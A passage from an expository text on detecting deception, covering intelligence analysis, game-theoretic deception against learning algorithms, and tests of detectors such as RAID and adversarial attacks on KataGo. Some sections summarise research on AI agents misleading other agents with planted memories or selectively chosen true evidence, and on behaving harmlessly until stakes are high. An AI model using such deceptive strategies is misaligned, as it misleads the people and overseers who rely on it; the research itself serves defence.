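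*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how the 50 analysts in that trial had worked. Those using the method were less likely to consider base rates. Four fifths of the untrained analysts had drawn up a similar matrix on their own, so the trial compared groups whose methods partly overlapped.

These analysts received exact statistics that they could take as accurate, which is rare in real intelligence work. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases about suspected gang members, with vague wording such as "likely" and informants of varying reliability. Each participant first translated the vague terms into probabilities, so the researchers could compare the final answers with those Bayes' rule would give for that person's numbers.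 The method did not improve coherence on any measure. Both groups revised their beliefs too little, and the same person often gave different answers to two cases with the same structure.

Karvetski and Mandel also review an experiment in which people using the method treated two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. An opponent who plants the same story in several places would benefit from this error.

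None of these trials included an adversary, and the participants in the largest one were not professional analysts. But the method is meant to improve how people combine evidence, and these trials give no sign that it does. Stech and Elsässer's revision at least has analysts estimate the right probabilities, and there is some evidence that teaching people to use them helps. In a 2015 study by Mandel, intelligence analysts gave probabilities for two alternatives and then chose between them. Only 53 percent consistently chose the alternative they had rated more probable, but this rose to 83 percent after a short course in Bayesian reasoning.

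### Deceptions that fit what the target believes

According to Magruder's principle, it is easier to strengthen a belief the target already has than to change it. Before the Normandy landings, for example, the Allies knew from decoded messages that Hitler expected a landing near Calais, and they worked to strengthen that belief.

The main evidence is Barton Whaley's collection of historical cases, which the US Army used in its manual. Of the 110 deceptions that fitted what the victim already believed, 106 (96 percent) achieved surprise, compared with 17 of the 21 (81 percent) that did not fit. If fit made no difference, a gap this large in that direction would arise about 2 percent of the time. But each group had only four failures, so reclassifying a few cases would change the result considerably.

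The sample is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Historians are drawn to successful deceptions, while a deception that failed because nobody noticed it may leave little record, so the true success rates are probably lower. The people who classified the cases also usually knew how they had ended, so they could easily decide in hindsight that a deception that worked must have fitted the victim's beliefs.

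The principle also doesn't help much to identify a deception. Even if 84 percent of deceptions fit the target's beliefs, an analyst needs to know what share of true reports do too. In a competent intelligence service, that share would probably also be high, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. The principle is more useful for finding where a deception would do the most damage, since people are least likely to question a false report that confirms an existing plan.

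Heuer gives several reasons why existing beliefs are hard to dislodge, one of which is that evidence usually arrives in pieces too small to change anybody's mind. In one extreme case, the British tried to make the Germans distrust one of the German agents they controlled, so that the Germans would trust the others more. The Germans went on believing in him, however blatantly suspicious his behavior was.

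People also keep beliefs after losing the evidence for them. In an experiment Heuer describes, researchers gave participants random feedback on how well they could tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones. Participants told they had done well still thought so after the researchers explained that the feedback was meaningless. An analyst who has written down a likelihood ratio for each report can at least delete the ratio for a discredited report and recalculate.

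### Seeing deception everywhere

Suspicion can also lead people to reject genuine evidence. In ten of Whaley's cases, an enemy obtained detailed plans before an attack. Five sets were fake, and the enemy believed all of them. The other five were genuine, and the enemy rejected four as fake. The recipients therefore judged only one case in ten correctly, though the sample is small and such mistakes are more likely to become famous than correct judgments.

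Early in the Second World War, a German aircraft made a forced landing in Belgium, and the officers on board failed to burn their plans for attacking Belgium and the Netherlands. The plans were genuine, but the Belgians thought the Germans could not be so careless and dismissed them as a plant. In North Africa, the British left a false map in an armoured car for the Germans to capture. It showed easy ground on the way to a strong British position, and the Germans believed it and took that route.

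In November 1977 Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was most likely a cover for an Egyptian attack. Sadat came, and Egypt did not attack. Heuer writes that deception is an attractive explanation because it makes confusing events look orderly and planned, when they may have resulted from accidents or ignored orders. Detecting it also makes an analyst look sophisticated. Once analysts assume deception, almost anything can seem to fit, a problem that plagued the CIA's assessment of the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko.

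Probability theory offers a partial defence. If an analyst says that a deceiver would show tanks on Eastside 90 percent of the time, the analyst must also accept that a deceiver would leave Eastside empty 10 percent of the time. If other hypotheses make an empty Eastside more likely than that, finding it empty is evidence against deception. An analyst who writes down the 90 percent in advance cannot later treat both outcomes as evidence of deception.

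General alertness is a weaker defence. Suppose a suspicious analyst assumes that opponents who are not doing H fake the sign 90 percent of the time instead of 30. The likelihood ratio falls from 2.6 to 1.1, so seeing the sign barely changes his belief. Heuer points out that an alert analyst is also likely to dismiss the wrong evidence, because whatever contradicts his expectations will look most like a trick.

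The political scientist Abraham Ben-Zvi gave the opposite advice, that analysts should give specific warnings more weight. He studied five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor, and found that such warnings had been available each time. But as Heuer notes, Ben-Zvi did not consider cases in which commanders had rightly ignored similar warnings, so his study cannot show how often such warnings are false.

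### Causal models of falsified evidence

The methods so far assign probabilities to evidence without representing how it came about. A causal model records what influences what, and can therefore distinguish a change in the world from a change in what an observer sees. In *Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios*, Fritzen, Forney and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into a planning method for AI agents. An agent can do three things to a variable, provided the model allows it:

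- investigate it, which reveals its value
- intervene on it, which changes its value
- misinform others about it, which leaves the value alone but changes what they will see if they investigate.

In the hidden-role game Mafia, a player can claim to be the detective without being the detective. An agent that only knows that detectives often make this claim may trust anyone who makes it, while an agent with a causal model can consider which roles would have a reason to make it.

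The planning method searches possible sequences of these actions and keeps a separate record of what each agent has seen. If one variable influences another, an agent that distrusts its reading of the first can investigate the second, as Jones would have advised. But Fritzen and colleagues report no experiments, and the search grows exponentially with the number of actions and players. They also assume that misinformation always succeeds, so the agent never has to deal with a fake that works only 90 percent of the time.

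*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a causal model to computer security, where attackers can insert false log entries to provoke a needless response. The defence learns a graph of which events can lead to which, uses it to filter the entries, and has agents with opposing roles check the result. This reduced needless responses when an attacker controlled part of the system. The paper also gives a mathematical limit on how often the defence breaks the true causal rules, but that limit depends on the accuracy of the learned graph. An attacker who could corrupt the data used to learn the graph might therefore weaken the protection.

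Researchers have also studied what an agent would have believed if it had received different information. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) models false memories in AI agents and proves that ordinary observations are enough to answer this question for one kind of input, given the contents of the agent's memory. The proof assumes that no hidden factor influences both the input and the memory. An adversary who planted a memory and then chose an input to exploit it would violate this assumption.

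A deceiver may not need to falsify anything. *Lying with Truths* (2026) describes how a group of AI agents can arrange accurate fragments, such as real posts and system logs, so that the target infers a causal link that doesn't exist. In a later study, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), researchers built artificial worlds in which no selection of the available evidence supported the target belief. Selected true evidence still led language models to adopt unsupported causal beliefs.

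Every item here is genuine, so the analyst has to ask how the sender chose it. Suppose two events coincide on 90 percent of days if one causes the other and on 10 percent of days if they are unrelated. A coincidence on a day picked at random is 9 times as likely if one causes the other as it is if they are unrelated. But a sender who can search 20 days of logs for a single coincidence will almost always find one if one event causes the other, and will find one 88 percent of the time even if they are unrelated. The same true report is then only about 1.1 times as likely if one causes the other.

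## How to learn from an opponent that exploits your learning

An opponent's past behaviour is evidence chosen by the opponent. A learner that treats past play as a sample of future play expects whatever it has seen most often, so an opponent can behave one way until the learner relies on it and then do something else. A pool shark, for example, loses on purpose until somebody offers to play for money, and then plays to win.

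### The deception bonus

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a player can gain from this kind of behaviour. A deceiver and a learner play the same game for T rounds. The learner considers only how often the deceiver has used each action, not the order. Under the rule the paper studies most, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the learner plays the action that would have earned the most against all the deceiver's past actions. This would be the right policy if the deceiver drew every action at random from a fixed distribution.

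They compare the deceiver's best sequence of actions with its leader strategy, the best mixed strategy it could announce and keep to:

deception bonus = total payoff of the best sequence − T × average payoff of the leader strategy

In one of their games, the deceiver shows heads or tails. The learner can guess which, or pass and receive a tiny guaranteed gain, *e*. Each cell lists the deceiver's payoff first and the learner's second.

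| | Learner guesses heads | Learner guesses tails | Learner passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deceiver shows heads** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, *e* |
| **Deceiver shows tails** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, *e* |

The deceiver's leader strategy is to show each side half the time. The learner then passes, and the deceiver earns 0. If the deceiver announced a noticeable bias, the learner would guess the more common side, and the deceiver would lose on average.

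Now suppose the deceiver announces nothing and alternates, starting with tails. The learner guesses heads when all three options are tied.

| Round | Shown so far | Learner | Deceiver | Deceiver earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Nothing | Guesses heads | Tails | 1 |
| **2** | 1 tails | Guesses tails | Heads | 1 |
| **3** | 1 tails, 1 heads | Passes | Tails | 0 |
| **4** | 2 tails, 1 heads | Guesses tails | Heads | 1 |
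| **5** | 2 tails, 2 heads | Passes | Tails | 0 |
| **6** | 3 tails, 2 heads | Guesses tails | Heads | 1 |

The last two rows repeat indefinitely, so the deceiver earns about half a point per round. Over 100 rounds it earns 51 points, and because the leader strategy earns nothing, the bonus is also 51. A person would soon notice the alternation, but this learner can't detect it because it keeps only the totals.

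Ahmadi and colleagues count any play as deceptive unless it follows a fixed, publicly known mixed strategy. This definition is broader than Ward and colleagues' and includes simply exploiting a predictable opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, anyone who knows the opponent uses ERM can predict its next move and win every round without first creating a false impression.

### How large the bonus can be

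The bonus has no upper limit. Suppose the deceiver in the coin game has a third action that takes 1,000 points from the learner if the learner passes and does nothing otherwise. The deceiver shows tails, then heads. The learner passes in round 3, and the deceiver uses the new action. The learner never passes again, but the deceiver can still win a point in every remaining round, for a total of 1,099 over 100 rounds. The leader strategy earns almost nothing, because a learner that knew of any real chance of losing 1,000 points would not pass.

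The bonus can also be zero. If one of the learner's actions is best whatever the deceiver does, the learner plays it regardless of the deceiver's record.

Sometimes the deceiver has to give up points first, as the pool shark does. In another of the games, a deceiver that always takes the best immediate payoff gets 1 per round. If it takes nothing in every other round, it can lead the learner into an action that gives the deceiver, say, 10 in the rounds between, for an average of 5. Ahmadi and colleagues also describe a game with only five actions for the deceiver in which the single large payoff becomes available after 12,900 rounds of preparation.

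In randomly generated games, 500 for each setting, the average bonus against ERM was much larger in zero-sum games than in general-sum games, where the players' interests can partly coincide. The bonus grew with the number of actions in zero-sum games but stayed low in general-sum games. In both kinds, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so the deceiver's advantage did not fade as the learner collected more data.

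They conclude that deception tends to bring large gains in competitive settings, but this depends on the learner. ERM without random tie-breaking is completely predictable, and predictability does the most harm in zero-sum games. Against better learning rules, a deceiver has much to gain only in general-sum games.

### What computational hardness protects

Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that finding a near-optimal deception against ERM is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient method can guarantee in every case a fixed fraction of the best payoff, or a total shortfall that grows no faster than T raised to some fixed power below 1. They leave open whether the result still holds in zero-sum games whose payoffs are whole numbers much smaller than the number of rounds.

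This result offers a defender little reassurance, because it concerns the hardest games and many games are easy. When the deceiver has few actions, an exact method works, and its running time grows as the number of rounds raised to the power of the number of actions. With three actions each and 25 rounds, that is on the order of 400,000 steps, which takes a computer almost no time. The deceiver also doesn't need the best plan and can use a simple one, such as alternating heads and tails, that requires no computation.

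Forgetting old rounds or keeping its rule secret also does little to protect a learner. If the learner remembers only the last *m* rounds, a faster method guarantees the deceiver at least half of the best possible payoff. If the deceiver knows only that the learner uses one of several such rules, it can try a plan for each rule and shift towards the plan with the highest payoff. When the list of rules is short and the game is long, this also gets the deceiver about half of the best possible payoff. The guarantee assumes that the deceiver has a harmless action it can repeat to clear the learner's memory.

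*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends the hardness result to a much wider class of learners in general-sum games. In zero-sum games, a deceiver that plays the best response to the learner's current strategy in each round, without planning ahead, gets a total payoff within the learner's regret of the best possible. This is close to optimal if the learner's regret stays low. It doesn't contradict the hardness result for ERM, because ERM's regret can be so large that the bound guarantees very little.

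### Learning rules that cap the opponent

Regret here is how much more the learner would have earned by playing its best single action in every round. A no-regret learner keeps its average regret per round close to zero in a long game, whatever the opponent does. ERM fails to do this in the coin game, where it loses 51 points in 100 rounds when passing every time would have lost nothing.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that in zero-sum games, the opponent of any no-regret learner can get at most the leader value per round, plus an amount that shrinks towards zero. The same is true in any game where the learner has only two actions. In general-sum games where the learner has three actions, an opponent can exploit many standard no-regret rules.

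The weak rules are "mean-based", meaning they rarely play an action whose total past payoff is well below another's. Deng and colleagues show the problem with a game like this one, where the deceiver chooses the row and its payoff is again listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader value is 0. The deceiver wants to play Bottom against Right, but if it announced Bottom more than half the time, the learner would choose Middle. Instead, it plays Top for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds and Bottom for the last 500. The learner's totals for what each action would have earned are as follows:

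| After | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **500 rounds of Top** | 50 | −500 | 0 |
| **Another 50 rounds of Bottom** | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| **Another 450 rounds of Bottom** | −450 | 0 | 0 |

A learner that always picks the action with the highest total so far plays Left for about 550 rounds and Right for the other 450. The deceiver earns nothing when the learner plays Left and 2 per round when the learner plays Right, an average of about 0.9 per round. Middle would have been the best response to Bottom, but it did so badly in the first half that the learner never plays it.

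This learner did well by the usual measure, because its total was close to 0 and no single action played in every round would have earned more than 0. But every time it played Right, the deceiver played Bottom, and Middle would have earned the learner 1. Swap regret measures this kind of mistake as how much more the learner could have earned by consistently replacing each of its actions with another, such as Middle for every Right. This learner's swap regret is about 450.

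A no-swap-regret learner keeps its average swap regret close to zero, and Deng and colleagues prove that this caps the deceiver at its leader value in every two-player game of this kind. They group the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, the deceiver's actions average out to a mixed strategy, and the learner's action must be close to a best response to it, because otherwise the learner would have done better by swapping to another action. The leader value is the most the deceiver can earn when the learner best-responds to a mixed strategy, so the deceiver can't earn noticeably more than that in any group.

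Learners can achieve this with known algorithms, which in effect track regret separately for each of the learner's actions, but they learn more slowly. The standard limit on swap regret is the limit on ordinary regret times the square root of the number of actions, so it is about three times as large with ten actions.

No weaker condition is enough. For any rule that can incur a swap regret of R, *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) constructs a game in which the deceiver earns R/2 more than its leader value. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) adds that no learning rule does better in the long run against every possible opponent.

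A deceiver whose gains are capped can still get its leader value, which may be high, and the learner never finds out whether anyone tried to mislead it. The cap protects the learner because the opponent now does as well with a fixed strategy as with any scheme that changes over time.

### Where the cap fails

Mansour and colleagues show that a learner with private information, such as how much it values an item at auction, can keep its swap regret low separately for each piece of that information and still be exploited. They define a stronger condition that restores the cap, but their method for meeting it goes through every way of assigning an action to each possible piece of information. With three actions and ten possible pieces of information, there are 59,049 such assignments.

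The cap is also a result about long games. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the deceiver's payoff can approach its leader value very slowly. Even in zero-sum games, a deceiver who knows the learner's rule can extract an extra amount about as large as the learner's regret, as Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show in *No Coin Left Behind* (2026). For the standard family of rules they study, the learner can at best limit this amount to roughly the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, that is about 0.01 per round in a game of 10,000 rounds and 0.2 per round in a game of 25.

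A deceiver that faces several learners may be able to manipulate them jointly, even if each has no swap regret. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, give the example of sellers whose pricing programs deal with the owner of an online marketplace. The sellers randomise independently, so together they can't respond as a single player would. Collina and colleagues construct rules that protect the group, but these require the sellers to compute an equilibrium among themselves in every round. They also prove that no fast method is likely to exist for games in general. Sharing a secret source of randomness would reduce the problem to the two-player case, but competitors may not trust each other enough, or the law may forbid it.

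### Attackers who imitate another type

A defender may also learn what type of opponent it faces and then commit to defences suited to that type. The opponent can exploit this by imitating a different type. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies a leader that learns an opponent's payoffs from its behaviour and then commits to a strategy. The paper shows that the opponent can gain a lot by imitation, but the leader can reduce its loss by designing its policy to account for imitation.

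In a small example, an attacker can strike a port or an airfield. It values one at 3 and the other at 1, and only the attacker knows which it prefers. It earns a target's value if it strikes while the target is unguarded, and the defender wants to keep the attacker's earnings low. For ten rounds, the defender guards each target half the time and watches which one the attacker strikes. It then sets its patrols and keeps them unchanged for another twenty rounds.

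Suppose the attacker prefers the port. While the defender is learning, the attacker earns 1.5 per round by striking the port, but only 0.5 by striking the airfield to look like the other type. Whether the deception is worthwhile depends on the later patrols.

| How often the defender later guards the apparent favourite | Honest attacker's total | Imitator's total |
|---|---|---|
| **75 percent (best if the attacker is honest)** | 30 | 50 |
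| **50 percent (ignores what it learned)** | 45 | 35 |
| **58 percent** | 40 | 40 |

A defender that believes what it sees concedes 50, worse than if it had never tried to learn. At about 58 percent, imitation no longer benefits the attacker, who can't gain more than 40 either way. The defender can use what it learned only because the attacker loses something by imitating. If the attacker lost nothing by striking the airfield at first, the defender's best later policy would be to guard both targets equally.

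Finding the best policy is much harder in larger games. Gan and colleagues prove that it is computationally intractable in general, although a leader that faces no deception can compute its strategy efficiently. Nguyen and Xu study attackers who deceive defenders of security targets in the same way. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) examines which false payoffs the opponent should pretend to have. The leader learns from either the opponent's responses or the opponent's payoffs, so it finds no contradiction if the opponent fakes consistently.

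### Targets that change to avoid a classifier

Spam filters face a similar problem, since spammers rewrite their messages to get past them. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated this as a game in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). They built a filter that anticipates the changes that would take a spammer the least effort, and in their tests it could greatly outperform an ordinary filter.

Suppose a filter scores messages from 0 to 10 for suspiciousness. Honest messages are spread evenly between 0 and 6, and spam evenly between 6 and 10. If the filter blocks everything that scores 6 or more, it makes no mistakes on old messages. But if spammers can rewrite their messages to lower the scores by up to 2 points, half of the spam gets through. A designer who expects this can move the limit down to 4, which stops all the spam again but also blocks a third of honest messages unless their senders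 rewrite them too.

Researchers in strategic classification, a term from a 2016 paper by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, study this choice when people know the rule and can change their features with some effort. The designer moves first, and should judge a rule by how well it works after people have responded to it. This requires a good estimate of how much effort the changes take. If spammers could lower their scores by 3 points instead of 2, a limit of 4 would let a quarter of the spam through.

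Regular retraining doesn't remove the problem. If a filter learns only from recent messages, spammers can stop using a trick until the filter no longer detects it, then use it again.

### Saving a surprise for high stakes

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod examines when a deceiver should use a means of surprise, such as a double agent, a broken code or a new weapon. Using it may reveal it, which could leave the deceiver without it when more is at stake. Axelrod argues that the deceiver should therefore wait until the stakes reach a certain threshold.

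He illustrates this with a dice game in which each roll represents the stakes of an event. After each roll, the player can either use the surprise, which wins twice the roll and ends the game, or hold it back, lose the amount of the roll and roll again.

| Lowest roll on which the player uses the surprise | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| **1** | 7.00 |
| **2** | 7.80 |
| **3** | 8.25 |
| **4** | 8.00 |
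| **5** | 6.00 |
| **6** | −3.00 |

With a threshold of 3, for example, the player pays and rolls again on a 1 or a 2. If V is the average value of the game, then 6V = (6 + 8 + 10 + 12) − (1 + 2) + 2V, so V = 8.25.

The best threshold rises when one event matters far more than the others. If the 6 on the die became a 60, a deceiver that waited for it would earn 105 on average, compared with 60 if it also used the surprise on a 5. The deceiver should then behave harmlessly in five events out of six, even though it loses something each time.

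A clean record at low stakes is therefore weak evidence of good intentions, as it is in Sobel's model of an enemy that builds up trust. Axelrod's threshold also implies that the informative part of a record is the highest stake at which the opponent did nothing. Suppose an observer thinks an opponent is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy with a surprise in reserve, and that an enemy's threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6. If nothing happens at a stake of 2, the observer can rule out enemies with thresholds of 1 and 2. This gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of a friend and raises the probability of a friend to 60 percent. A hundred more quiet events at stakes of 2 or less would not change that probability, but one at a stake of 5 would raise it to 86 percent.

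This assumes that the enemy had the surprise all along and could have used it each time. Axelrod points out that the stakes also depend on whether the surprise is relevant. An enemy with a surprise for tank warfare has little reason to use it in an air battle, however important the battle is, so its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it would behave in a tank battle.

Enemies also use a surprise sooner if they expect to lose it. In the original dice game, the best threshold falls from 3 to 2 if the player has an even chance of losing the surprise each time they hold it back, and losing it also ends the game. Axelrod later applied this reasoning to cyber attacks. In the Ford School of Public Policy's *Robert Axelrod*, he names two properties that determine the timing. Persistence is how long a flaw in a system is likely to stay undiscovered if nobody exploits it, and a persistent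 flaw lets the attacker wait for very large stakes. Stealth is how well the attacker can exploit the flaw without anyone noticing. An attack on centrifuges, for example, included a component that showed the control room the correct speed. An attacker who can use a flaw unnoticed has less reason to save it, and a record that looks clean may already contain attacks.

Axelrod warns that leaders may become overconfident in their predictions of an opponent just when the stakes get large. One remedy he suggests is to keep the stakes from rising suddenly. For example, negotiators can sometimes divide a troop withdrawal treaty into stages of similar importance, so that neither side ever has much more to gain from a surprise violation than before.

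## How to test a detector against real and adaptive adversaries

Most of the evidence so far comes from games, and a method that works in a game can fail in a real conflict. In a game, the rules, payoffs, opponent and full list of moves are known, play can be repeated many times, and the truth is available afterward. Real conflicts often lack these conditions, and each missing condition makes a different kind of inference less reliable.

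### What games supply

How much bluffing an observer should expect depends on the payoffs. Suppose 30 percent of a poker player's final bets are bluffs. That is too many if he bets half the pot and too few if he bets the whole pot. An observer who doesn't know what the other side stands to gain can count its bluffs but can't tell whether to challenge it more or less often.

If Purple knows every move Green could make, it can reason by elimination. For example, if Green can come only through Eastside or Westside, evidence against Eastside is evidence for Westside. That evidence is much less useful to Purple if Green may have found a third route.

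When observers know their opponent, they know his aims, so they can use goal recognition to count a detour as evidence against a goal. But a detour could be a trick, a mistake, standard doctrine, or the shortest way to a goal that nobody has listed if observers don't know who is in command or what he wants.

Repeated encounters make it possible to estimate how often an adversary deceives. Detecting even a poker player who bluffs far too often takes dozens of revealed bets, but a commander may have met an enemy only three times. If the enemy was honest each time, its deception rate could still be as high as 63 percent, because an enemy with that rate would be honest three times in a row about one time in 20.

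Finally, poker players often see each other's cards at the end of a hand, so they can check whether they read a bluff correctly. When the truth never comes out, nobody can score a detector properly, because undetected deceptions look like honest behaviour in the records. Suppose an enemy deceives an intelligence service 20 times and the service catches eight. If it never learns about the other 12, its records will show a perfect detection rate. Historians can sometimes fill in the gaps, as in the reconstruction of Midway, but they have the advantage of knowing how the battle ended.

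In *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, Kott and Milks (2016) report that they tested RAID, a military prediction program, on simulated wargames because they found very few real battles with good enough data on where the enemy had actually been. A quicker alternative is to ask experts to judge a program's output, as the developers of the battle-planning program CADET did.

### CADET's convincing plans

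CADET turned a commander's outline of a brigade attack into a detailed schedule of up to 500 actions. Kott and Ownby report a test in which nine Army and Marine officers graded plans for five scenarios without knowing whether CADET or human staff had produced them. On a scale of 1 to 10, where 5 meant typical quality, CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4. With a standard deviation of about 2, the difference was not significant. A plan took about 16 person-hours by hand and 0.4 with CADET.

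CADET did no look-ahead and could not reason about deception, yet its plans seemed to anticipate enemy actions several moves ahead, and the officers never complained that they took too little account of the enemy. Its rules linked each action to a likely enemy reaction and each reaction to a counteraction. For example, when a unit had to pass through friendly lines, one rule searched for enemy artillery within range and added a hypothetical bombardment to the plan, and another rule then added a response.

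CADET also planned backwards from key events that the human commander had chosen. Preparations for an enemy action therefore appeared early in the schedule, which made the plans look farsighted, though Kott and Ownby call this foresight "largely an illusion".

The officers could judge whether a plan resembled good staff work, but nobody in this test fought against it. An enemy who knew the artillery rule might have placed dummy guns within range to make CADET assign real forces against them. So expert approval is weak evidence that a program can cope with deception, even when the experts don't know which plans came from the program.

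### RAID's trials against live opponents

RAID had a more demanding test, because its human opponents could choose their own moves. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the programme from 2004 to 2008 to develop software that could estimate an enemy's positions, goals, deceptions and next moves during an urban battle, quickly enough for a commander to use. One part predicted enemy actions, and another searched for feints, decoys and hidden forces.

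*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports two experiments from 2005. A "Blue" commander fought each scenario twice, once with RAID and once with a staff of four experienced people. Five wargamers played "Red", an insurgent force. The games in each pair were several days apart, and Red did not know whether it was facing RAID or the staff.

Blue scored higher with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs. If RAID and the staff were equally good, RAID would do at least this well by chance about 24 percent of the time. In the second experiment, the average scores were 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. RAID was clearly better at predicting movement, as the staff's predicted positions were on average about twice as far off as RAID's.

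The evidence on deception is much thinner. Red attempted nine feints, of which RAID identified four and the staff three. Four out of nine is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 14 to 79 percent. Ownby and Kott also don't report how often RAID warned of a feint when there was none, so a program could have matched its score just by issuing more warnings.

In these experiments both sides could see the location, strength and movement of every unit. In later trials, Blue began with information on only about 20 to 25 percent of Red's forces. Kott and Milks measured the radius at which circles drawn around the estimated positions would contain half of Red's actual positions. That radius was 76 metres or less for 60 percent of RAID's estimates, and 115 metres or less for the same share of the staff's.

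This is a substantial advantage in finding hidden forces, but the measure excludes the half of Red's positions that RAID located worst. A deceiver may need to hide only one ambush, and RAID could miss it badly without its score getting worse.

Kott and Milks compared RAID with a human staff because a program's error depends partly on its opponent. A program that does well against a clumsy deceiver may fail against a skilled one. If the staff face the same deceiver, their errors show how hard the task was. But the comparison applies to other deceivers only if the program's estimates stay close to the staff's whatever the deceiver does. An opponent who studies the program can make the estimates diverge by finding tricks that fool the program but not people.

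In the trials, Red did not know which opponent it faced. This made the comparison fair, but it also prevented Red from adapting to RAID. In one game, RAID identified a "cowardly" enemy team on Blue's flank. Blue's commander left the flank without reinforcements, and the team never attacked. A Red commander who knew that RAID estimated emotions could have told a team to act frightened and then attack the exposed flank. Giving Red a copy of RAID to practise against would have tested this.

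### Beating superhuman Go programs

Researchers have run that kind of test on programs that play Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Both players can see the whole board, the rules are fixed, and an attacker can practise for millions of games, which makes it easier both to build a strong program and to find its weaknesses.

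Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacker against a frozen copy of it, and the attacker could query the copy's output for any position but could not see its weights.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick and trained a second attacker, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This attacker won 96 percent of games against the patched program, even when KataGo searched enough to be much stronger than any human.

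Both attackers played Go so poorly that human amateurs could beat them. KataGo could beat professionals, but it lost to these attackers because it badly misjudged positions that were rare or absent in its training. Human experts also learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first trained KataGo on examples of the ring attack. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. The researchers then trained new attackers against each finished program.

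| Program | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| **KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions** | Altered ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| **The same** | Makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| **KataGo, May 2024, also trained on those two attacks** | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| **KataGo after nine rounds** | Ring from the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
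| **The same** | Ring from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| **Vision transformer** | Adapted ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and more search also helped in several cases. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the altered ring won only 27 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 search steps. The win rate of the separately trained attacker in the table fell from 81 percent to 4 percent when KataGo searched 4,096 steps instead of 512.

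However, none of the defences withstood every new attacker. The May 2024 network, the latest that Tseng and colleagues tested, still lost more than half its games to a variation on an attack that its developers had known about since 2022. People can easily recognise and defend against these variations.

Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation. After training on ring positions, KataGo never lost to the original ring attacker. A test using only that attacker would have shown complete success, but not whether KataGo could withstand new attacks. The spam filter's perfect score on old messages had the same limitation.

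The results for KataGo show that winning against strong ordinary opponents doesn't establish how a program will do against an opponent trained to beat it. Poker and Stratego programs that approximate equilibrium play may be harder to exploit, and Tseng and colleagues suggest trying similar training methods in Go.

### Professional hackers and decoys

In the Tularosa Study, professional red-teamers attacked a simulated computer network. Red-teamers are experts whom organisations hire to break into their systems and find weaknesses. The defender was the one using deception, and the attackers had to work out which machines were real.

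*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from 123 of the 139 participants. Each participant worked alone for a day on a copy of the same network, which had 50 real machines. For two of the four groups, the network also contained 50 decoys. The decoys looked like ordinary machines in a scan, but every attempt to break into them failed. The researchers told some participants, including some whose network had no decoys, that there might be deception on the network.

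The table shows how many successful break-ins participants reported and how many attempts to use the most popular attack on real machines set off an intrusion detector.

| Group | People | Reported successes, average | Detected attempts on real machines, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No decoys, no warning** | 35 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| **No decoys, warning** | 28 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| **Decoys, no warning** | 30 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
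| **Decoys and warning** | 30 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Decoys slowed the attackers down. Participants who faced them typed commands aimed at an average of 23 real machines, compared with 32 in the groups without decoys. A later summary, *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022), reports that every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before breaking into a real machine.

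Warning people about deception did not help them avoid it. Warned participants touched their first decoy after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned ones, apparently because some went looking for the deception. One wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception."

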